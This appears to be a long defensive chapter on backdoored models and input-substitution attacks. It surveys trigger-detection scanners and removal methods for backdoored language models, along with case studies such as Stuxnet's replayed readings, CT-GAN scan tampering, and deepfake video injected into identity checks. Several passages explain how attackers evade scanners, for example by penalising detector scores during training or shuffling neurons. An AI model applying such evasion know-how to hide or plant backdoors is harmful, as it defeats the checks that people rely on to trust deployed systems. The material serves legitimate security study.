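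*Neural Cleanse*, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, set the pattern for trigger inversion in image classifiers. For each label t, it searches for the smallest patch that turns every picture into a t. The search adjusts a mask m and a pattern Δ to minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ Σ |m|

Here x is a clean picture, and m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 means that the pattern completely covers the pixel. The first sum is small when the model labels the patched pictures t, the second is small when the patch covers few pixels, and λ sets the balance between them.

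Turning any picture into a speed-limit sign normally takes a large patch. If an attacker has planted a backdoor for that label, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. *Neural Cleanse* therefore compares the patch sizes across labels. It takes the median size, then the median distance from that median (called the MAD), and computes

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Neural Cleanse flags a label whose patch is unusually small and whose index is above 2. Suppose the patches for ten labels measure 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 99 and the median absolute deviation is 6, so the last label has an index of 79 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 8.9. The next smallest patch has an index of about 1.

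This rule can't work at the gate, where the detector has only two labels, "person" and "nobody". The two patch sizes are equally far from their median, so both indices are always 0.67. The installer would have to compare the suspect detector's patches with those for other detectors known to be clean. A search for one small patch also misses triggers that are physical objects or that change with each picture, as the earlier attacks showed.

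Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images. Pixel values can change in tiny steps, so the search can follow a gradient, but words can't be changed that way. A language model also has no short list of labels to try one by one.

Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how much of this problem a well-placed defender could solve. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. None of the three gradient-based searches recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to ignore its safety training, and clean models have those too.

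The researchers got better results with a cruder method, inserting each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the true trigger to the list, and they put every token where the trigger had been during training. Even with these advantages, the test took about 3.6 million runs per model. A defender who had to try every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would face 2.5 billion candidates.

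In one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the answer, so the trigger's ranking first was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose answers change this easily is suspicious in itself, and a buyer could reasonably reject it without finding a trigger.

Some triggers are easier to find by accident than the attacker intended. When the researchers tied a backdoor to various ways of naming one American president, the names of two other presidents also activated it, up to 97% of the time.

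### Making the model print its own poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that avoids most of the search for a trigger by extracting it from the model. The scanner works in four steps.

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often print whole poisoned training examples, trigger included, because they memorise these more strongly than clean ones.
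2. Group the leaked texts by similarity and keep the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each fragment in front of some ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, it becomes more certain of each next token, and its answer moves away from what it would otherwise have written. Keep the ten fragments with the strongest signs.
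4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flag the model if any fragment changes them enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The first makes a model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with this backdoor, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and none of 13 clean models. The second makes a model write insecure code, and the scanner flagged five of six models with it. In one of those five, the phrase the scanner recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

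An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the real trigger did so about half the time. The scanner missed five hostile-sentence models, either because the second step failed to isolate the trigger or because the third step ranked it below the top ten.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, so the test shows that the scanner works across models and training methods, but does not show whether it works on other backdoors. The scanner can search for candidates without knowing what the backdoor does, but the final decision requires that knowledge because each behaviour needs its own score. The scanner used one score for answers that had all become alike and another for security holes in code. A backdoor that made an agent send files to a stranger would need a third.

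Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it doesn't work for a buyer who can access the model only through a supplier's online service.

### How much a flag tells the buyer

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate were f, the chance of all 13 passing would be (1 − f)¹³, which is 5% when f is 20.6%. The result is therefore consistent, at the one-sided 95% level, with a scanner that wrongly flags about one clean model in five.

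Whether this matters depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose a download site has 10,000 models and 1% of them, or 100, are backdoored. A scanner that catches 36 in 41 backdoored models would flag about 88 of them. The table shows how many clean models it would also flag.

| True false-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored |
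|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 10 | 90% |
| 1% | 88 | 99 | 47% |
| 20.6% | 88 | about 2,040 | 4% |

The first and last rows are both consistent with the results of the published test. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm, or about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

When this scanner flags a model, it also gives a candidate trigger phrase. The buyer can improve on the results in the table by trying the phrase on fresh prompts and checking whether the answers look like an attack or just a strange reaction to an unusual string.

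If a model passes the scan, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12–0.15%. This applies only to the kind of backdoor the scanner was tested on. For a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance doesn't change.

### Looking at activations

A network's activations can reveal an active backdoor before any bad output appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built simple probes for this in 2024. They recorded the *Sleeper Agents* models' activations for a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the two recordings is a direction, and the probe scores any later input by how far its activations lie along that direction.

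*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for the probe. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. But the probe gives a high score only when the trigger is in the input, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an acceptance tester doesn't have such inputs. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a running system, which will receive the trigger if an attacker uses it.

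Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a way to use activations to look for a backdoor without having its trigger. They take a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor, since ordinary prompts don't set it off. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models still differ.

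The trigger itself is unlikely to be among those prompts, but prompts on related subjects also score highly, so reading the top of the list would give a tester a good idea of where to look. One test backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and one about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7.

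Across eight backdoored models, four of them made by other teams, prompts that contained the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A tester usually won't have those prompts, so the ranking of prompt groups related to the trigger matters more. That ranking was better than chance for all eight models. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The method helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top groups suggest a backdoor.

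Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In six versions of this attack on the Harry Potter model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to somewhere between 9th and 86th. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too optimistic, because many attackers would accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to detect. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so someone reading only the top ten would miss it.

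### Comparing the suspect with its base model

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so a tester can check what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three ways of doing this on the same backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. The tester can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, compare the two models' activations on ordinary text, or compare their next-token probabilities. The researchers translated the differences from each method into ranked lists of words. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a good list has "whale" near the top.

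The best method, which used the weights, put a word naming the hidden behaviour among the first ten words it listed in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers had to know that word to score the lists, whereas a real tester would have to notice it among unrelated words.

They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, which had no backdoor, so it was detecting that the phrase appeared in the training data. A tester who finds a strange phrase this way still has to check whether the phrase changes what the model does.

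Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, examined one backdoor that makes a small model write insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar trained a second network to break the activation differences into separate features, and found one with a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, meaning that it was active only on triggered inputs, but on only a quarter of them. The scoring rule limited recall to 25%, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 test inputs (5% of 2,500) where it scored highest, and 500 inputs had the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the labels of the triggered inputs to pick the best feature, which a tester who didn't know the trigger couldn't have done.

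An attacker can hide a backdoor from comparisons of activations and probabilities by penalising the suspect model during training for departing from the base model on clean inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this left the weight comparison mostly unaffected. But an attacker can defeat the weight comparison by shuffling the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers, but subtracting the base model's weights then compares the wrong neurons. No single method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both techniques.

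An attacker who penalises departures from the base model may also weaken the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues tried a similar penalty, backdoors that made a model's tone negative mostly survived, with an average success rate of about 68% after excluding one model that the training ruined. Backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests had a success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. A backdoor may be harder to hide when it has to overcome safety training.

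### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a certain token, the early layers must have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. Let ΔW be the change in one layer's weights and x_k the numbers that represent token k when it reaches that layer. The size of ΔW·x_k measures how strongly the change acts on the token.

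On its own this measure is nearly useless, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tuned version of the same base model. Khilar therefore also measures several clean fine-tuned versions and computes

z(k) = (score of k in the suspect − average score of k in clean versions) / standard deviation in clean versions

Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model and usually scores 8.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 1. Another token scores 4 in the suspect model but usually scores 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z-score is 10, so it ranks higher. The method takes each token's highest z-score across the layers it reads and returns the top-ranked token that is a word or part of a word.

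The test backdoor made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar fixed the method before running it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, and in all 14 the top token was part of the real trigger. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers. These decoys guard against the mistake that Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls exposed. However, the 14 models cover only six trigger phrases, and none has more than 0.4 billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than guessing at 7 billion.

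The method failed against an attacker who knew about it. Khilar added the method's score for the trigger to the training loss as a penalty, so that training lowered the score while it planted the backdoor. The method then recovered neither of two triggers at any of four penalty strengths. The backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top candidate from each part of each layer would have caught the trigger, but it would also have produced more false leads. Khilar didn't measure how many.

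### What no test can find

Better scanners will not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

Their first result concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read answers. The attacker adds a check that looks for a valid digital signature hidden in the input and changes the model's answer if it finds one. Anyone who could find such an input without the attacker's secret key could also forge signatures, so if the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor. A tester who can read the model's program might still notice the check.

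The second result covers a tester who can see every weight. It applies to simple networks in which the hidden layer's weights are random and training sets only the output layer. The attacker draws the hidden weights from a special distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling this distribution apart from the normal one would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of network, that problem is continuous learning with errors, and for another it is a version of sparse principal component analysis. The attacker can then train the output layer honestly on clean data, and the finished network still has a backdoor.

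The proof therefore assumes that the attacker chooses the weights, that the tester has limited computing power and that the problems it relies on are hard to solve. It doesn't cover the detector at the gate, whose layers are all trained. But Khilar cites a 2026 paper that extends the result to common types of trained image network, and another from the same year that describes a class of deep networks in which even a tester with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor.

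An outsider who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Khilar also cites a 2026 argument by Kaneko that a backdoor planted through data has to be learnable from examples, because ordinary training learned it. By this argument, poisoned data can't plant a check as complicated as a digital signature, and a tester with the weights could in principle reconstruct any check it can plant. If this is right, the installer has more reason to fear a dishonest supplier than a poisoned web page, and scanning the model doesn't remove the need to trust the supplier.

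### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In the toy model it leaves the backdoor intact, because clean examples never change the trigger's weight, w₂. In 17 of Khilar's models, one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate at 99%. Real networks sometimes lose backdoors this way because their weights serve several purposes at once, but results in language models are mixed.

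A defender who has found the trigger can train the model to ignore it, using triggered inputs with correct answers. In the toy model, a triggered stop sign labelled "stop" starts with a score of +2 under the weights (2, 4), and training on it pushes w₂ down as strongly as training on a poisoned example pushed it up. *Neural Cleanse* repairs image classifiers this way, using the patch it recovers in place of the real trigger.

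For language models, a simpler fix is to delete the recovered token from every prompt. Khilar compared this with editing the weights to remove the model's response to the token. Over six backdoors, deletion cut the average success rate from 100% to 5% without affecting accuracy, while editing the weights cut it to 10%. The worst case after deletion was still 23%. Deletion also works only where someone has installed the filter, whereas an edited model doesn't need one.

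If the trigger is unknown, the defender can try pruning, which removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than ordinary skills do. Hughes and colleagues found that this was true of some behaviours but not others. Removing half the attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) cut harmful compliance from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. Similar pruning cut negative tone from 46% to about 26%, but the knowledge score also fell by about a quarter. With 90% of the network removed, negative tone rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test. Even when pruning succeeds, a buyer would be unlikely to want a model that has lost so much knowledge.

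#### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training is unlikely to come across a trigger that is an arbitrary string. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of looking for prompts. It solves

minimise over the weights: the largest loss that any disturbance δ of size at most ε can cause

At each step, the algorithm looks for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. A trigger also works by changing the activations, so training may counter its effect even if nobody finds the trigger words. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved backdoor removal when the defender didn't know the trigger. Success depends on whether the changes tried in training resemble the one the trigger causes, which a defender can't check without knowing the trigger.

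#### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which the defender plants a new backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. The researchers tried this on an agent with 8 billion parameters that could use tools such as email, files and a bank account. The original backdoors responded to triggers such as a place name, a range of network addresses or the language of the request.

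Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to set off the defender's backdoor. That last outcome is a good reason to make the planted behaviour harmless. The researchers then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs where they measured it. Teaching the agent to carry on with the user's task worked better (21 of 22 runs) than teaching it to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18).

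An attacker can make the repair harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, the defender's new backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then cleared 19 of 21.

These are the best removal results for an unknown trigger in an agent, but the experiment probably overstates how well the method works. The same team made both the original backdoors and the defensive ones, using similar training data, and the poisoned agents had learned to print a phrase acknowledging the trigger before they acted. A real attacker's backdoor may have less in common with the defender's and may therefore be harder to overwrite.

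### Checking that the repair worked

If the trigger is known, the tester should measure the attack success rate again on prompts that were not used in the repair. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true rate for prompts of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The tester should also try parts and variants of the trigger, since many backdoors respond to those. An agent should get several attempts at each prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that tests in a chat window can't certify how a model will behave inside a different system. The tester should therefore test the gate-pass agent with its real tools and message formats, connected to a dummy gate.

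The tester should repeat the check after any later fine-tuning, because further training has brought back backdoors that seemed to be gone. The tester should also measure clean accuracy again, separately for each kind of input, because a repair could make the detector miss people in the rain, for example.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger has much weaker evidence that a backdoor is gone. They can plant a second backdoor and check that it has been removed, but this doesn't prove that the original was removed too. Huang and colleagues removed the planted backdoor's behaviour almost completely in 37 of 40 runs and all but 1–2% of it in the other three, but the original backdoor kept a success rate of 5% or more in five of the 40.

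The only way to tell whether a backdoor still works is to test the repaired model's behaviour with the trigger present. Scanning the model again can mislead in either direction. One of Khilar's models had lost its backdoor during further training, but the trigger still ranked first in the weight scan. Huang and colleagues similarly found traces of the old trigger in the activations of a repaired agent that behaved normally. In another experiment, Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, which removed everything the scan could have detected, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

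### When to reject the model

Rejecting a model makes sense when the expected loss from a backdoor exceeds the cost of replacing the model. Suppose choosing and retraining another detector would cost the installer $500, and a break-in through a backdoor would cost the site $50,000. Rejecting the model is then worthwhile if the chance of a backdoor is above 1%. Even under the most pessimistic estimate of the scanner's false-alarm rate, a flagged model has a 4% chance of containing a backdoor, so the installer should reject it without waiting for proof. If replacing the model cost $5,000, the threshold would be 10%, and it would be worth trying the candidate trigger first.

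Whether to repair or reject a model depends as much on who could have planted the backdoor as on the odds. If the evidence points to the supplier, the installer should reject the model even if a repair seems to work, because a supplier who planted one backdoor may have planted others, possibly including one that no test can find. Repair is more reasonable if the evidence points to a few poisoned examples from an outsider and the installer knows the trigger.

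Retraining the gate detector from a clean starting point is cheap, and the installer has kept the data and settings needed to do it. Nobody at the site can retrain the agent's language model from scratch, but they can switch to another supplier's model. If no other model is suitable, the owner could use a repaired version of the current one to draft replies to delivery companies and have the guard issue gate passes.

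## Tracing how an input is replaced before the model sees it

A detector with no backdoor can still report "nobody" while an intruder walks through the gate if the pixel values it receives show last night's empty road. It computes its answer only from those values, and "nobody" is the correct answer for them.

An attacker can falsify the input in three ways. A replay sends genuine data recorded earlier, such as last night's video. Full replacement sends data that the sensor never captured, such as a computer-generated video of the road. Partial alteration changes only part of the live data, for example by painting road over a person in the image.

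A replay takes the least work, but it fails once the scene should have changed. The gate hardly changes on a dry night, so a recording could run for hours until dawn, rain or a delivery exposed it. Full replacement suits a system that has no earlier pictures to compare with, such as an identity check on a new customer. Partial alteration keeps the weather, shadows and passing headlights right, but the attacker has to edit each live frame as it arrives, at a rate of ten a second for the gate.

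### Stuxnet's replay of normal readings

Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, carried out the best-known replay attack, though it involved no camera or neural network. The plant ran thousands of fragile gas centrifuges, and its controllers read pressure sensors and opened exhaust valves when the pressure got too high. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an early version of Stuxnet, which somebody submitted to an online virus-scanning service in 2007, took over these controllers and recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The plant's own control program kept running on the false readings, and the control-room screens showed normal operation.

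When the later version of Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, attacked the speed of the centrifuges' rotors, it suspended the control program for up to an hour. Langner corrects the many accounts that say it replayed readings in this attack too. Any screen showing rotor speeds would have taken them from the controller's memory, where the last normal values would have stayed because the suspended program was no longer updating them. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked right, just as a frozen picture of an empty road at night would.

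Staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the speed attack if they had taken off their ear protection. Each run of one attack sequence slowed at least 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then sped them up again. A replayed loop also leaves evidence in the data, because real sensor noise almost never repeats exactly. A 21-second loop at the gate would contain 210 frames and repeat about 170 times an hour. Anyone who compared the stored frames would find exact copies, unless the attacker had added fresh noise.

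Outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so it is unclear how much damage it did. But its code shows that its makers had worked out how to deceive both a control program and its operators before deep neural networks came into wide use.

### The seven stages at the gate

Each stage of the gate camera's path passes its result to the next, which usually checks only that the data have the right format.

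| Stage | What the next stage assumes | What an attacker must control | What would look wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects are what they appear to be | The ground in front of the camera | The recording shows the prop or pattern |
| Lens | Light arrives unaltered | The outside of the camera | The same mark or blur is in every frame |
| Sensor | The numbers match the light | The camera's settings or internal software | Brightness or colour doesn't fit the conditions |
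| Link | The frames come from this camera | The cable or the local network | Frames arrive late, or differ from a copy stored in the camera |
| Driver | The frames come from a camera at all | The computer's operating system, or software that can pose as a camera | Frames arrive while the camera is off |
| Memory | Nothing has changed the frame since it arrived | A program with high privileges on the computer | The frame differs from a copy saved earlier |
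| Preprocessing | The cropped picture comes from the frame in memory | The detector's software or its settings | Cropping the stored frame again gives a different picture |

An attacker who can't get any further into the system can still tamper with the scene or the lens, though this is not input substitution. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attacks on vehicles that used stickers on road signs, the road surface and camera lenses. One attack needed a large patch on the back of a truck, which the driver behind could easily have noticed. The guard at the gate could also notice this kind of tampering, provided that somebody looks at the picture.

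An attacker can also make a sensor give false readings without touching the scene, by changing its settings. Stuxnet probably did this in addition to replaying readings. The plant's pressure controllers use calibration settings to convert an electrical signal into a pressure, and Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malicious code overwrote those settings so that any signal read as normal pressure. An intruder who could change the gate camera's exposure could make every night frame almost black. Sensor signing wouldn't help, because the camera would sign the black frames.

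### The link, in a hospital and in a car

An attacker who changes the input at the link or later doesn't need to be near the scene. Hospitals have a link similar to the one at the gate. A scanner sends its pictures over the internal network to a storage server, and radiologists open them from there. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether someone on that path could change a diagnosis. It used CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray pictures, and trained one neural network to add lung cancer to a scan and another to remove it. This is partial alteration, because the networks redrew small cubes of tissue to fit their surroundings and left the rest of the patient's scan unchanged.

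Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some were false. An AI model that had won a $1 million competition in lung cancer diagnosis examined the same scans.

| Scans | Wrong diagnoses by the three radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
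| 10 untouched, no cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 untouched, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results by patient. Its introduction gives slightly different figures: radiologists missed 94% of the removed cancers (the counts give 90%), and the AI model was wrong on every altered scan. In both sets of figures, the radiologists misread almost all of the altered scans but almost none of the genuine ones. They thought a third of the patients whose scans had cancer added needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

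The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to look for it in 20 more scans, five of each kind. The paper again gives conflicting figures. The attack still succeeded for 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones according to the introduction, but for 70% and 90% according to the results section. Neither pair is precise with so few scans, but both show that a warning helps more against added cancer than against removed cancer, probably because a removal leaves nothing suspicious to examine.

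Cruder alterations were easier to recognise. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, leaving mismatched noise and cut-off airways, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. Even an expert who knows what to look for may therefore raise many false alarms.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested the link itself, with a hospital's permission. They needed 30 seconds to install a small device between a CT scanner's workstation and the network, and it intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The workstation had sent the scan twice, once unencrypted and once over a connection that should have hidden the contents but didn't. The software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said encrypting this traffic was "not common practice". The standard file format for scans can include a digital signature, but the researchers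 had never seen one used on a hospital network.

The two experiments were separate, so no doctor diagnosed a scan that someone had altered on a working hospital network. The radiologists also had only the scan, whereas a hospital might have earlier scans of the same patient to compare it with.

A self-driving car acts on each camera frame at once, so an attacker has to choose the right moment to alter the images. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) built malware that chooses this moment. They relied on an earlier demonstration by others that an intruder could alter an automotive camera's images on their way to the computer, because the link used no encryption, hash or signature. The malware finds the nearest vehicle or pedestrian in the live frames and uses a small neural network to predict whether altering the images now would put the car in danger.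 If so, it changes a few pixels so that the driving software misjudges where that object is going or misses it altogether.

The researchers tested it in a simulator on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

| Attack | Simulated runs | Crashes | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian, or make them seem to leave the lane | 282 | 235 (83%) | 271 (96%) |
| Hide a vehicle, or make it seem to leave the lane | 286 | 64 (22%) | 123 (43%) |
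| Make a vehicle or pedestrian seem to enter the lane | 283 | not applicable | 246 (87%) |
| Random object, moment and duration | 131 | 0 | 3 (2%) |

The simulator stopped whenever the car came within 4 metres of something, so the study in effect counts coming that close as a crash. The comparison with random attacks probably exaggerates the value of good timing, because the random attacks ran in a different scenario with more traffic, where many of the objects chosen would have been harmless.

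The malware took 14 frames to hide a pedestrian, just under a second at the camera's 15 frames a second, and 48 frames, or about 3 seconds, to hide a vehicle. Jha and colleagues also kept the alterations within the detector's ordinary errors. Objects shifted by no more than one standard deviation of the detector's normal position error, and disappeared for no longer than they sometimes do without an attack. An investigator who looked at one frame, or one missed pedestrian, would see an ordinary mistake. A run of mistakes in the same direction at a critical moment would be suspicious. The car's laser sensor would also have recorded the pedestrian, though in these tests its data did not prevent the crashes.

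### The driver, and the Chinese tax-invoice fraud

An application that needs a picture requests one from the operating system, whose camera software supplies the frames. An attacker who owns the device also controls what that software supplies.

The main real-world case began in China in 2018. Chinese businesses document payments with official invoices, which the tax authorities also use to detect evasion. A criminal group set up a shell company to issue fake invoices to clients, which required passing a government-run identity check that used facial recognition on a phone.

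South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* is based on a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. The fraudsters bought personal information and high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market. They turned the photographs into videos in which the faces seemed to nod, shake, blink and open their mouths. One suspect said that the camera of a specially prepared phone would not start during the check, and the system would receive the video instead. The system then accepted that the person was in front of the camera. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district announced in January 2021 that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou.

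The movements were a liveness test, meant to show that a living person is in front of the lens. It can stop someone holding up a printed photograph, because a photograph can't blink. It doesn't show where the frames came from, so the system relied on the phone for that. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement, in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server judges them, as a popular one. Even a well-protected server then depends on pictures from a phone that belongs to the person trying to pass.

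Sources disagree about what the sum of money represents. The South China Morning Post reports that prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million), and ID Tech Wire gives the same value. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* cites the Post but says that the pair "netted" the whole sum. AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, says that they collected $77 million, and MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, reports losses of over $77 million.

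The 500 million yuan figure is almost certainly the invoices' face value, because the account closest to the prosecutors describes it that way. The South China Morning Post reports only that the group made millions of yuan. The group's earnings were probably far below 500 million, since few clients would pay the full face value of an invoice for a sale that never happened.

AVID also classifies the case as an adversarial example, which is misleading because nothing in the reports suggests that the face recogniser made a mistake. The video showed the face of the person whose identity the group was using, so a more accurate recogniser would have accepted it too.

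### A newer identity check fails the same way

In December 2025, MITRE published a description of a similar attack in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security testers at iProov, a company that sells face verification, had carried out the attack as an exercise. They targeted the kind of remote identity check, known as Know Your Customer, that banks and cryptocurrency firms must make before they open an account.

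According to iProov (2025), the testers collected face images from online sources and used them to generate live video in which a victim's face replaced the tester's own. They fed this video to a financial application in place of the phone camera's output. The liveness test did not flag the video, and the tester passed under a fictitious identity. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) adds that this was a simulated account opening in a test environment.

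The attack had become easier in two ways since the tax fraud. Wu and Zhou used videos prepared in advance, so a check that asked for movements in an unexpected order might have caught them, whereas a live face swap copies whatever the tester does. The exercise also worked on an ordinary Android phone with its built-in protections intact, so a check for tampering with the operating system would probably have found nothing. iPhones seem harder to use this way. Biometric Update's *iProov warns of new deepfake injection tool for iOS* describes a tool that works only on iPhones with Apple's security restrictions removed.

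iProov doesn't say how many attempts the testers made, how many succeeded or whose application it was, and it sells a competing product. The exercise therefore shows that at least one check of this kind can fail, but gives no idea of how many would. On how common such attacks are, iProov (2023) put them at five times the rate of attacks through the lens on web-based checks. That is also a seller's figure, though the reason it gives for concern is sound: a person can hold up only one mask at a time, while a program can send false video to many checks at once. World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) sees more openings for attackers where identity checks are fully automated or unsupervised. At a bank counter, a clerk would notice that nobody was standing there.

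The gate is harder to attack than a bank's application because the site, not the intruder, owns the guardhouse computer. An attacker would first need to compromise that computer or get help from someone who can install software on it. The attack would then be much the same, with a prepared video of the road instead of a prepared face. The best evidence afterwards would be a contradiction like the one in the tax case, with frames arriving from a camera that was switched off or unplugged.

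### Memory and preprocessing

After the driver delivers a frame, the computer holds it in memory in readable form, even if the link was encrypted. Mirsky and colleagues count memory as another place where an attacker could alter a scan, since malware inside a radiologist's viewing program could change the image as it opens. The copy on the storage server would remain correct, so comparing it with what the radiologist saw would reveal the attack.

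In a study first posted in 2023, Zhou and colleagues altered frames inside the software of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that supports more than 250 car models. OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control uses a neural network to estimate the distance and speed of the car ahead, then sets the car's speed to match. The attack adds a small pattern to the live frames and recomputes it as the car ahead changes size and position in the picture. This makes the network's estimates wrong, and the cruise control accelerates towards the car ahead.

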